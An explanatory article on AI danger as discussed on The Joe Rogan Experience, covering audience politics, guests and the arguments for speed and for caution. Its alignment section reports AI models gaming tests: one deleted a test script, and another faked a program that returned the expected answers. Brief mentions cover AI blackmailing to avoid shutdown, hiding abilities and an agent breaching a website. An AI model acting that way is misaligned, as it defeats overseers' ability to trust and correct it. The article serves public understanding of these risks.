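# AI danger on The Joe Rogan Experience

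## The show and the claims about AI danger

The Joe Rogan Experience is an American interview podcast and one of the most popular in the world. Its host, Joe Rogan, born in 1967, is a stand-up comedian and a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts league. He started the show with Brian Redban, a video editor who had filmed his comedy tours, and they streamed the first episode live on December 24, 2009. The show had its first guests within two weeks and began posting video episodes on YouTube in 2013. By November 2026, its archive held more than 2,500 episodes.

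In 2020 Rogan licensed the show to Spotify, and full new episodes appeared only there from that December until February 2024. Under a second contract, they returned to YouTube, Apple and Amazon. Spotify renewed again in October 2026, on similar terms according to CNA's *Spotify renews multiyear deal with podcaster Joe Rogan* (2026). Charts differ on whether the show is still the most popular podcast in the United States. Edison Research ranked it first by reach in the second quarter of 2026, while Apple's list for the year ranked it third, as The Daily Beast reported in *Joe Rogan Ousted From Top Spot on Podcast Chart* (2026).

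Episodes usually run two to three hours, occasionally five, and most have a single guest. The talk is unscripted, and guests include comedians, fighters, scientists and company founders. A claim about AI may therefore come from a computer scientist who has studied the subject for a decade or from Rogan himself while talking with another comic. He does not present himself as a journalist. "We're not press people," he said in November 2026, in remarks quoted in RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Dubs It a 'Sickness' That People Take Podcaster Opinions* (2026). This looseness has caused trouble before, when the musician Neil Young led a boycott of Spotify in 2022 over COVID-19 vaccine claims on the show. Afterwards, Spotify promised advisory labels on COVID episodes and Rogan said he would do better at balancing perspectives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joe Rogan renews multimillion-dollar podcast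 deal with Spotify* (2026).

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. Speakers define the threshold differently, so two people can agree about what today's models do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. The investor Marc Andreessen told Rogan in 2026 that chatbot models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached AGI, and that they outperform top human experts in many domains. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026), which relays his remarks, describes AGI as mastery of *all* human intellectual tasks.

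A further step is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, explained the idea to Rogan in July 2025 with a comparison to squirrels. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* reports him saying that no group of squirrels could work out how to control people, however many acorns someone gave them. The comparison illustrates how large the gap in ability would be, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a system.

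Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This is difficult because people can only reward what they manage to specify. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of a student who is rewarded for correct homework and copies a classmate's answers. The teacher wanted the student to learn but rewarded only correct answers. Software does the same thing. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers gave a learning program points for hitting green blocks along the course to guide it toward the finish, but it went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

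Newer systems still have this problem. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the script that tested its work. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, could not build a piece of database software, so it read the test and wrote a fake program that returned the expected answers. Krakovna and colleagues blame the instructions, and they add that a better learner finds loopholes that a worse one would miss, so precise instructions become more important as systems improve.

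Alignment and control are related but separate. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned *to a party* when it pursues that party's objectives. A misaligned system might still stay under control if the safeguards are good enough, and a system aligned to one party may not serve anyone else's interests.

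An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A war that killed a billion people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide tyranny that never ended would. The half-joking term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. Yampolskiy told Rogan that the heads of AI companies put theirs at 20 to 30 percent. Rogan put Yampolskiy's own at 99.9 percent, and Yampolskiy did not object. These figures are hard to compare because Yampolskiy explained his as meaning that nobody can control superintelligence *indefinitely*, which sets no deadline, while a person who answers 20 percent may be thinking of the next few decades. The 20 to 30 percent range is also Yampolskiy's own summary of what company heads believe, and expert opinion as a whole varies much more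 widely.

### Five claims that run together

On September 29, 2026, Rogan told the comedian Sam Morril that AI was "1984 on steroids", then immediately compared it to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The remarks appear in indy100's *Joe Rogan shares his fears over the future of AI*. George Orwell's novel is about a state that watches its citizens. *The Terminator* is about machines that attack their makers, and *The Matrix* is about machines that have already replaced humans as rulers of the world. Each story describes a different threat, which would call for a different remedy. Rogan's show often combines these claims with two others, about weapons and jobs.

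The first claim is that AI escapes human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, sets out three conditions for this to happen. A system must be able to undermine control, for instance by concealing its actions, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. It must tend to use those abilities, either because someone directed it to or because training gave it goals that nobody intended. And people must deploy it where it has enough access to do damage. The review found early signs of the abilities in February 2026, though not at a level that would permit escape, and reported that experts disagree widely about whether AI will ever reach that level.

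Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". By this they mean that there is evidence for it, but the evidence has serious flaws, mainly that artificial laboratory setups may not predict behavior in real use. The rating is not an estimate of probability. The studies cover systems from mid-2025 or earlier. According to indy100, OpenAI apologized in the week of the Morril episode after an autonomous AI agent breached an Australian government website. The breach was far less serious than a permanent loss of control, but it happened outside a laboratory, where the studies lacked evidence. If the claim is right, it supports independent testing before release, tight limits on what AI agents are allowed to access, and a slower pace until the tests are trustworthy.

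Yampolskiy also described to Rogan a less dramatic scenario, in which people come to rely on AI and surrender control "without ever voting on it". Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate, passive kind of loss of control. Tests for deception would do little to prevent it, but rules that keep people competent and in charge of important decisions might do more.

When people use AI as a weapon, the system does what its user asks. The danger is serious only if AI gives attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere, the developer's safeguards fail to stop them, and defenders gain less from the same tools. The evidence here is more concrete. Bengio and colleagues cite company security analyses of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyber operations. They also report that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would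 help novices make biological weapons, which is weaker than showing that they would. The natural policy responses are to screen users, refuse dangerous requests, and take care with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, alter and run out of the developer's sight.

A government or company could also use AI to control people. This would require systems that make it easy to watch or steer whole populations, an owner in command of those systems, and no court, electorate or competitor strong enough to restrain the owner. Solving alignment would not prevent this, since a system perfectly aligned to a secret police force pursues the force's aims. The natural remedies are to limit surveillance and spread the technology widely. But spreading the technology conflicts with keeping it from attackers, because open-weight models that prevent a single firm or state from monopolizing AI also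 give attackers access to it.

The claim that AI takes jobs depends on systems that do paid work well and cheaply, employers who reorganize around them, and an economy that creates new work too slowly or for different people. It does not require AI to rebel or intend harm. Even capable AI does not necessarily replace workers. Andreessen told Rogan that doctors already rely heavily on AI for diagnosis and treatment, and those doctors are still working. The relevant policies are retraining, income support and taxes on the gains, since a ban on superintelligence would not help a clerk whom an existing model can replace.

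Rogan himself often goes further and claims that AI will replace humanity as the next form of life. In an episode with the comedian Sam Tallent, he called AI "digital life" and predicted that it would displace humans as the apex predator within five to ten years, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير جديد يتعلّق بالذكاء الإصطناعيّ*, an Arabic report that relays the Russian broadcaster RT (so the wording has been translated). For this forecast to come true, AI systems would have to maintain and copy themselves without human help and end up in charge. Uuk and colleagues found only two usable studies of self-copying, and their results conflicted. Rogan's claim also includes a judgment that such systems would count as living things, perhaps even as heirs. The argument about lost control doesn't depend on that judgment, because a machine need not be alive to be dangerous. People who think humanity can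 choose whether to be replaced will want a ban on building the successor, while those who think replacement is inevitable will not ask for any policy. Rogan told Tallent it was already too late to stop AI from taking over society.

When these claims are run together, evidence for one gets credited to another. The Tallent episode also covered lost jobs, AI that blackmails people to avoid shutdown, and a foreign state in possession of superintelligence. In November 2026 Rogan discussed a run of outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft, spoke of a "digital life form" about to be born, and said there was much evidence of something that "they're not totally in control of". RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Sounds Alarm Over Major 'Worldwide' Tech Outages* (2026) lists more ordinary explanations. Microsoft blamed a software bug, and the transportation secretary blamed a faulty router installation. If these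 explanations are right, the outages support none of the five claims.

### Speed and caution

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that slowing it does more harm than it prevents. They argue that a shortage of intelligence limits medicine, science and most kinds of wealth, so every year of delay means deaths that better tools would have prevented. In their view, those deaths are close to certain, while predictions of extinction rest on a chain of guesses about systems that do not exist. They also argue that engineers make technology safe by using it and repairing what breaks, and that one country's decision to stop would not stop its rivals. Finally, they say heavy rules tend to end in regulatory capture, where the rules serve the large firms they were meant to restrain because those firms can best afford to comply.

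The case for caution is that the worst AI outcomes cannot be undone, and people can learn by trial and error only if they survive their mistakes. This argument does not require a high p(doom), because even a modest chance of permanent loss can outweigh a delay in benefits that would still arrive. Accelerationists will answer that those benefits would come too late for people who die waiting. A company that slows down alone is also at a disadvantage against its competitors, which is a reason to coordinate. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until companies share safety standards and for governments to put international coordination first, as RadarOnline reported in *Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (2026).

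The two sides disagree about facts as much as values, including whether dangerous systems will first cause small, survivable incidents that serve as warnings, and whether an agreement can bind competitors and rival states. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Accelerationists stress the first risk and advocates of caution stress the second.

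### The same words to different listeners

Most listeners bring their politics to these arguments. A partisan cue is information about which political side holds a view, and people use it as a shortcut to their own opinion. Many words used to discuss AI danger could work as cues. "Safety" may suggest crash tests to one listener, and a company restricting what people can hear to another who remembers the fight over vaccine talk on this show. "Regulation" can sound like a restraint on big technology firms or a favor to them. "Superintelligence" now has a second meaning. According to indy100, President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and suggested "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so a proposal to ban superintelligence could now sound like a proposal to ban chatbots. Rogan's own politics are mixed, so when he says that AI frightens him, listeners cannot easily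 associate the remark with either party. He backed Bernie Sanders, later endorsed Trump, supports abortion rights and gay rights, and now opposes Trump's immigration enforcement strategy and the Iran war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joe Rogan doesn't want politicians on his podcast anymore* (2026).

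## Who listens, and whether the audience moved right

Survey results on the politics of Rogan's audience differ, mostly because the surveys cover different groups. Nearly all Americans who regularly get news from the show lean Republican, but only about a third of weekly listeners call themselves Republicans.

The charts show a very large audience. Spotify ranked the show first in 2026 for the seventh consecutive year, according to TheWrap's *Amy Poehler's 'Good Hang' and 'On Purpose With Jay Shetty'* (2026). In 2025 it topped the yearly lists of Spotify, YouTube and Apple in the same year for the first time, according to Pew Research Center (2025). In 2026 it fell to third on Apple's list, behind the true-crime show Crime Junkie and The New York Times' The Daily. El Diario de Sonora's *El podcast de Joe Rogan cae al tercer lugar* (2026) reports more than 18 million followers on Spotify and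 21 million subscribers on YouTube, but the two groups overlap and many followers rarely listen. Spotify also set a low bar in its 2025 data, counting as a listener anyone who played two minutes or half of a show, whichever came first, according to The Daily Beast's *Joe Rogan Hits New Record as Spotify Reveals Most Popular Podcasts* (2025).

### People who get news from the show

The starkest figures by party come from *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed 9,482 US adults between March 10 and 16, 2025, from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Respondents marked which of 30 news sources they had heard of. From those, they picked the sources they generally trusted for news, then those they distrusted, and then those they regularly got news from. Pew counted independents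 who lean toward a party as members of it.

Fifty-seven percent of adults had heard of the show, and 12 percent regularly got news from it. Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to get news there regularly (22 percent against 2 percent) and to trust it as a news source (31 percent against 3 percent). Familiarity explains little of this gap, since 63 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats had heard of the show. Among those who had, about half of Republicans trusted it, compared with about one in 17 Democrats.

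About eleven in twelve people who get news from Rogan lean Republican, based on Pew's party figures. The Republican and Democratic camps are about the same size, so 100 people from each would include 22 Republicans and two Democrats who get news from him. That is 24 out of 200, which matches the 12 percent Pew observed. Because Pew rounds its figures, the true Republican share of this audience could be anywhere from about 90 to 94 percent, before sampling error.

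Someone who plays the episodes with comedians and fighters on the drive to work may never think of the show as news, and would answer no to Pew's question. The number of people who like the show is therefore probably much larger than 12 percent. In 2022 the polling company Morning Consult found that one in ten Americans called themselves avid fans and another two in ten casual fans, according to UnHerd (2022). People also come across Rogan's remarks outside the show. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, found that 22 percent of its US sample had seen or heard news or commentary from him within a week, according to the BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests*. That was the week after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and the group included a disproportionate number of young men, according to Flashes & Flames' *'Trust in news' is stable but X soars*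 (2025).

### The wider audience

In mid-October 2024, the podcast measurement company Edison Research (2024) called the show's weekly audience "politically balanced": 35 percent were independents or something else, 32 percent Republicans and 27 percent Democrats. Eighty percent were male, 51 percent were aged 18 to 34, and 21 percent were Hispanic or Latino. Two weeks later, Edison Research's *Who Joe Rogan Listeners are Likely to Support in the Election* (2024) reported that 54 percent leaned toward Trump, 26 percent favored Kamala Harris, and 16 percent were undecided.

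So the party labels hid much of the lean. Even if every Republican listener preferred Trump, at least 22 of his 54 percentage points came from people who did not call themselves Republicans. Pew would have counted many of those people as Republican leaners. Still, about two-thirds of the listeners who had chosen between the two candidates preferred Trump, well below eleven in twelve. The wider audience seems more mixed than the news audience, and the difference in labels explains only part of the gap.

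*The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by four economists, uses tracking data instead of surveys. The firm Luth Research recorded what a panel of people played on YouTube and Spotify between January 2023 and October 2025. Men accounted for 83 percent of the time spent on Rogan, and the median age of his audience was 35. Young men spent almost five times as much time on Rogan as on Fox News online, but men aged 19 to 28 accounted for only about 15 percent of the hours spent on his show.

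Polls about Rogan himself give different numbers, because people can like or trust him without listening. YouGov's *Favorability of Media Figures* (2026), a survey of 1,139 adult citizens taken in February and March, found that 38 percent viewed him favorably, 35 percent viewed him unfavorably and 26 percent were unsure. New York Times polling in summer 2026 gave him a net favorability of +62 among young Republicans but only +2 among all voters, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Names Person 'More Popular' Than Trump With Young GOP*.

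The Daily Beast's *Joe Rogan's Massive Influence Over Men Revealed in New Study* (2026) reported a survey of 3,001 men by Precision Strategies and Tunnl Data. It found that 49 percent of the men trusted Rogan, a higher share than for any other figure tested, and that 41 percent of Democratic men did. The 41 percent isn't directly comparable with Pew's 3 percent, because Pew asked Democrats of both sexes whether they trusted the show *as a source of news*. A man can trust Rogan's sincerity, or his advice on exercise, without wanting news from him.

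### Whether "heterodox" fits

Listeners are heterodox here if their views do not follow one party's positions and they distrust established institutions and media. Pew's political typology provides a test of the first part of that definition. Pew surveyed adults from November 17 to 30, 2025, and divided them into nine groups using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers. The group sizes below come from Pew Research Center's *The 2026 Pew Research Political Typology* (2026), and the figures on news use come from its *News source use varies widely across the political typology groups*. Multiplying each group's size by its news-use figure gives its share of the show's news users.

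| Group | Share of US adults | Regularly get news from the show | Share of its news users (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Apologies Right | 9% | 42% | 31% |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12% | 26% | 26% |
| Unconventional Right | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Tuned-Out Middle | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 18% | 4% | 6% |
| Left-Out Left | 12% | 6% | 6% |
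| Loyal Liberals | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Leftward Progressives | 7% | 1% | 1% |

The No Apologies Right and the Faith First Conservatives together make up about a fifth of adults but 57 percent of the people who get news from Rogan. In PBS's *survey reveals political and cultural factions shaping the midterms*, Jocelyn Kiley, Pew's director of political research, called them the "all-in" groups on the Republican side. Their views are the least likely to depart from the party's.

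The Unconventional Right better fits the idea of a heterodox listener. Pew Research Center (2026) describes its members as Republican-oriented, with conservative values in many areas "but not across the board". They get news from Rogan at one and a half times the average rate, but make up only 18 percent of his news users. A generous count could add the Tuned-Out Middle, who have little interest in politics, and the Left-Out Left, who feel ignored by government and are skeptical of politics, according to Fox 5 New York's *Americans split into 9 political groups in new research*. The total would still be below 30 percent. But the typology sorts people by their answers on many subjects, so someone in an all-in group can still disagree with the party on a single subject, such as AI.

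*Podcasting the Crisis of Masculinity* (Stecula, Young and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Rogan's audience crosses party lines and shares a distrust of institutions, skepticism about accepted knowledge, belief in conspiracies, and distinct attitudes toward gender and race. The study used two national probability samples, one of 2,907 people in October 2022 and one of 1,000 in November 2023. It has not been peer reviewed, and both samples predate Rogan's endorsement of Trump, so some of the Democrats in them may have stopped listening since.

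Distrust of the media also no longer sets Republicans apart from their party. Shearer and colleagues found that Republicans are more likely to distrust than trust most of the 30 outlets on Pew's list. "Heterodox" describes weekly listeners reasonably well, especially their distrust, but it doesn't fit the people who go to Rogan for news well.

### What "moved right" could mean

The claim that Rogan's audience moved right may mean that Rogan moved right, that different people tuned in, or that the same listeners changed their votes. There is good evidence that Rogan moved right, though he has partly moved back.

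Rogan spoke warmly of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, during the 2016 and 2020 presidential campaigns. Disputes over COVID-19 then set him against public health authorities and much of the press. He interviewed Donald Trump for almost three hours in October 2024 and endorsed him on November 4, the day before the election, crediting Elon Musk with making the case. In September 2026 he said he had turned to Trump because of COVID mandates, forced vaccination, open borders and rules about pronouns. He added that he had been "left-wing my whole life", according to RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Mocked for Labeling Trump Supporters 'Rabid' Despite Endorsing Prez* (2026).

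Rogan began criticizing Trump within months of Trump's return to office. During 2025 he attacked the deportation drive and demanded the release of the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He also rejected Trump's claim that hacked voting machines had cost him the 2020 election, saying "I don't think they have any evidence" (Sommerlad, 2025, *Young people are turning on Trump, new poll shows*). In 2026 the war in Iran became one of his main complaints, because Trump had campaigned on ending wars.

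Rogan did not break with Trump completely. In April 2026 he attended the White House signing of an order on psychedelic drugs, according to The Daily Beast's *Joe Rogan Trashes 'Deeply Unpopular' Trump After MAGA Wipeout*. After Republicans lost both chambers of Congress that November, he said Trump's side had "lost most of the country" but still praised the closing of the border. RadarOnline's *Joe Rogan Turns on Donald Trump After 2024 Endorsement* (2026) noted that he did not formally withdraw his endorsement.

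Ash and colleagues split the show's transcripts from December 2011 to August 2025 into 466,328 overlapping passages of 256 words and had an OpenAI language model label the political slant of each one. Most of the political talk was populist, meaning it set ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Left-wing populism was more common until 2021. Right-wing populism then overtook it and peaked around the 2024 election.

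Only 8.5 percent of passages from Rogan's show had any slant, compared with between a third and two-thirds on the nine cable news programs the economists studied. The cable programs also almost always kept to one slant, while Rogan's show repeatedly switched between left and right. The transcripts cover whole conversations, so part of the shift may come from his guests, and they end before his sharpest attacks on Trump.

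It is much harder to tell whether different people tuned in, because the published surveys did not ask the same kind of listener the same question over several years. Morning Consult's *Few Politicians Have Appeared on Joe Rogan's Podcast* (2022) already found a Republican lean among avid fans. FluxVlog's *Politicians Should Be Targeting Joe Rogan's Fans, Data Shows*, a copy of the findings, puts the share identifying as Republican at about half. Edison's 32 percent in 2024 and Pew's eleven in twelve in 2025 more likely differ from that figure because avid fans, weekly listeners and news users are different groups than because Republicans left the show and then returned in large numbers.

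Comparisons with older Pew data have a similar problem. Pew's 2019 survey asked about political and election news in the past week, not about regular news sources, and Pew warns against comparing it directly with the newer survey. The commentator Hanania made that comparison in *Conservatives Still Don't Read, but Now Listen to Rogan*, where he called Rogan's rise the biggest change in Republican news habits since 2019.

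### Whether listeners changed their votes

Comparing listeners with non-listeners cannot show whether Rogan changed anyone's vote, because people who already agree with him may be more likely to listen. Ash and colleagues therefore used Ultimate Fighting Championship events, where Rogan is the best-known commentator, as a source of exposure to him unrelated to people's own politics. In the 150 days after an event in a county, the chance that a young man there played Rogan content on a given day rose by almost half a percentage point relative to other residents, a large change given that the panel average was below 1 percent.

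The economists then used voter records to test whether men aged 19 to 28 changed which party's primary they voted in during the two years after a local event, compared with young women, older people, and places that had no recent event. In 2024, when Rogan backed Trump, the gap between young men and young women in Republican primary voting widened by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the gap at other ages. In the 2016 and 2020 presidential primaries, when he favored Sanders, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points. Boxing matches and NASCAR races produced no such pattern.

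The reversal matters because Trump has close ties to the UFC, so a fight night might win him votes without any help from Rogan, but it would be unlikely to win votes for Sanders. Trump's own appearances at fights could still account for some of the 2.5 points in 2024. The events may also have brought more young men to the polls. Only the Democrats had a seriously contested presidential primary in 2020, and only the Republicans had one in 2024, so extra turnout would have shifted from Democrats to Republicans, as Rogan did. The null results for boxing and NASCAR count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

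The voter files do not record who listens to the show. The study is therefore good evidence that exposure to Rogan moved some young men in both directions, but weaker evidence about his regular audience, most of whom are older.

Young men have since swung back, moving more than 30 points to the left in the November 2026 midterms, according to New York Times analysis quoted in The Week's *Why is the podcasting manosphere turning its back on Trump?*. By then, Rogan's approval among them had fallen 11 points since Trump's election, although IBTimes UK's *Podcasters Who 'Laundered' Donald Trump to Victory Are Haemorrhaging Young Men* notes that this is a decline in favorability, not a documented loss of listeners. Rogan had turned against much of Trump's program over the same period, but so had many young men who never listen to the show.

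## Which guests speak about AI, and how the interviews work

Most guests who discuss AI on the show run, invest in or work for an AI company. The table lists the main guests from 2018 to 2026, including people who build or finance AI, people known for warning about it, and Andrew Yang, who ran for president on the claim that automation was destroying jobs. Episode numbers appear only where a transcript or listing confirms them. The last column gives the claim each guest is mainly associated with, but this is a rough guide because most conversations mix several claims.

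| Guest | Episodes | Occupation | Stake in AI companies | Main claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | 2018; 2020 (#1470); 2023 (#2054); 2024 (#2223); 2025 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Co-founded OpenAI, founded xAI | Loss of control |
| Andrew Yang | 2019 | Presidential candidate | None known | Jobs |
| Nick Bostrom | 2019; 2026 (#2525) | Philosopher | None known | Loss of control |
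| Sam Altman | 2023 (#2044) | Head of OpenAI | Runs one | Jobs |
| Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin | 2023 | Co-founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology | None known | Loss of control |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2024 | Inventor and futurist | Works for Google | Replacement, as a merger of people and machines |
| Jeremie and Edouard Harris | 2024; 2025 | Co-founders of Gladstone AI | Their firm advises on AI security | Weapons |
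| Marc Andreessen | 2024; 2026 | Venture capitalist | Invests in many | Control of people; jobs, a fear he rejects |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2025 | Head of Meta | Runs one | Jobs |
| Amjad Masad | 2025 (#2344) | Head of Replit | Runs one | Jobs, a fear he partly rejects |
| Roman Yampolskiy | July 3, 2025 (#2345) | Computer scientist | None known | Loss of control |
| Jensen Huang | 2025 | Head of the chipmaker Nvidia | Sells chips to most of them | Loss of control, which he plays down |
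| Aravind Srinivas | July 1, 2026 (#2521) | Head of Perplexity | Runs one | Unclassified |

Srinivas is unclassified because the episode description on VoiceRank, a podcast index, says only who he is and what his company makes.

Much of the AI talk on the show happens outside these episodes. Rogan opened a 2023 episode with the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman by saying that ChatGPT scared him and asking what "your AI people" had done, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for #1934*. *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes him discussing AI regulation for about 12 minutes at the start of #2331. In April 2026 he talked about AI's rapid advance with the comedian Luis J. Gomez, according to Shortform's *#2486*. Soon afterwards he and Caleb Hammer, a personal finance adviser, discussed whether AI makes a college degree less valuable than a trade, according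 to Shortform's *The Joe Rogan Experience*.

The list also makes some episodes look more focused on AI than they were. Masad and Rogan spent long stretches on Gaza, vaccines, back pain and powerlifting. Nobody outside the show knows whom Rogan chose not to invite or who turned him down, so the list cannot prove that he prefers one side.

### Guests with money in AI

In eight of the 13 rows, the guest runs, finances, supplies or works for an AI company. Gladstone AI is a less clear case because it sells advice about the dangers of AI models rather than the models themselves.

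Rogan began the Yampolskiy interview by saying that he heard two very different answers about AI, depending on how much money the speaker had in it. He said people with AI companies all told him it would be a net positive for humanity. Yampolskiy replied that this was "actually not true", because the same people were all on record as saying AI would kill everyone. The exchange appears in Speak's *#2345*, a machine transcript. Both men overstated their case, because Musk owns an AI company but has warned about AI for years, and Masad runs one and expects it to do far more good than harm.

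An appearance is also good publicity. Andreessen's venture capital firm posted his conversation with Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), on its website. The accompanying summary describes AI as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation", meaning that it adds to what people can do instead of replacing them.

In 2026 the show also took sponsorship money from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. One sponsored episode was #2499, with the musician Marcus King. Its notes, listed in Anghami's *#2344*, included a prompt to download the Perplexity app. Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, was a guest within weeks. His company was already worth $18 billion a year earlier, according to Kahn's (2025) *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI into an $18 billion would-be Google*. VoiceRank lists BetterHelp, a therapy company, as the sponsor of the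 video of his episode.

There is no evidence that the sponsorship got Srinivas an invitation or easier questions. Rogan was alarmed about AI both before and after the deal. But by the test he put to Yampolskiy, listeners also have a reason to ask about Rogan's own interests.

### One interview, step by step

Masad founded Replit, a company whose software writes programs from plain-language descriptions. He grew up in Jordan in a Palestinian refugee family and began using computers at six. His episode shows how Rogan usually conducts an interview. This account follows the transcript in Speak's *#2344*.

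The main discussion of AI began about 37 minutes in. Masad predicted that AI would turn everyone into an entrepreneur, and Rogan contrasted this with a future in which everyone lives on a government income and machines do everything. When Masad said he did not believe in that future, Rogan answered, "Okay. Good. Help me out, man." He then asked an open question, inviting Masad to give the "rose colored glasses view" of AI.

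Masad then talked for almost three minutes while Rogan asked only two short questions. He described large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as statistical machines trained on huge amounts of data. In his view they remix what people have already written, which is useful but has not produced a fundamentally new idea. He doubted, for example, that a machine trained on Newton's theories could arrive at quantum mechanics. Rogan asked whether creativity was uniquely human "for now", and Masad accepted the qualification.

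Masad cited the physicist Roger Penrose, an earlier guest, to explain why people might be special. Penrose's argument relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that for any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can build a statement that means, in effect, "these rules cannot prove this statement." If the rules proved it, they would prove something false, so consistent rules cannot prove it, and the statement is therefore true. Penrose concludes that a person can see a truth that a machine following those rules can't prove, so the mind is not such a machine.

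Masad himself called the last step "a bit of a leap". The person knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and nobody has shown that people could recognize consistency in rules as complicated as those of their own minds. Neither man raised this objection, and no other guest was present.

Rogan said the argument made sense and restated it in terms of whatever lets people make poetry, jazz or literature: "There's something to us that's different." He typically turns an abstract argument into an example that any listener can follow, but this example left out the argument's logic, since a machine could write a good poem without solving Gödel's puzzle.

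A few minutes later Rogan brought up morphic resonance, the biologist Rupert Sheldrake's idea that natural systems inherit a collective memory from similar systems in the past. He asked his producer, Jamie Vernon, to find a definition and read it aloud. The search also showed that most scientists reject the idea and that critics call it pseudoscience. "Of course," Rogan said, but both men went on treating the idea as interesting. A search earlier in the episode had been more useful. Rogan recalled that surgeons who play video games make about 25 percent fewer mistakes, and the result on screen showed 37 percent.

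Masad told a story about an operations manager who used Replit to build inventory software for $400, after a supplier had quoted $150,000, and then sold it to his employer for $32,000. Rogan pushed back, pointing out that Masad was judging AI by people who used his product and got good results. Masad replied that his users came from every walk of life. This did not answer the objection, because a varied group of successful users still leaves out everyone who failed. Rogan moved on to workers whose whole identity is tied to a job that may suddenly disappear, and said he feared some would turn to drugs.

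Two hours into the interview, Rogan asked how far away superintelligence was. Masad answered with the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself an enormous number of times. This works because the rules of Go determine who won, so the program can grade its own moves. Coding is similar, since a computer can run a program and test whether it works. Masad therefore expected rapid progress in code and mathematics. He thought progress in literature and philosophy, which have no such test, would depend on more data from human workers.

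The argument depends on whether skill in subjects with clear answers carries over to other subjects, and Masad said there was no evidence yet that it did. Tests can also mislead, as when GPT-5 Mini faked a database to get the expected answers. But building AI is largely coding and mathematics, so a system that mastered only those two might still speed up the development of its successors. Masad allowed that AI's ability to train itself might be "the point of takeoff". He was describing the models of mid-2025, and Andreessen made far larger claims for those of 2026.

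Before the interview ended, Masad demonstrated an app he had made on his phone on the way to the studio. He did a few squats on camera, and the app reported that his form was bad. Rogan suggested other exercises it could check. The demonstration was entertaining, and it also gave Replit several minutes of free advertising.

### The opposite answer in the next episode

In the following episode, Yampolskiy argued that people cannot control superintelligence indefinitely. Rogan had asked Masad for reassurance, but he asked Yampolskiy what he saw when he was alone at night and worried. Rogan also added to the fears, saying that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities.

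The question of human uniqueness came up again after about 20 minutes. Yampolskiy described a scenario he didn't believe, in which people have some inner experience that machines can never have, and a superintelligence might keep people around for it. Rogan, who had just told Masad that there was something different about people, mocked the idea that a superintelligence would care, calling it "such an egotistical perspective".

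These two positions are compatible, since human creativity might be unique and still be worthless to a machine. Rogan said something close to this when he told Yampolskiy that poetry means nothing to a flower. But Masad doubted that AI was on course to outdo people at everything, while Yampolskiy's warning depends on it doing so. Rogan agreed with much of what each man said, and in the first 40 minutes with Yampolskiy he never raised Masad's doubts about remixing. He did say that he had tried hard to believe the optimists and that they made him feel better for a while, but that what they said "doesn't resonate".

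Rogan questioned Yampolskiy's central claim less closely than his more exotic belief that people probably live in a computer simulation. He asked why a superintelligence would waste its resources on a simulation, and suggested that one like this might not have been invented yet.

### The race to release

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin were known as critics of social media, where companies competed for attention and the public bore much of the harm. On the show in 2023, they argued that AI companies were in a similar race, which pushed every company to release its systems too early.

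The argument holds even if no one is reckless. Suppose two companies would both prefer another year of testing. If only one releases, the other loses customers and investors. If both release, neither gains much of a lead, but each is better off than if it alone had waited. Each therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does, and both test less than they wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rogan applied the same reasoning to countries when he spoke to Yampolskiy, saying the United States has to build powerful AI because otherwise an enemy will.

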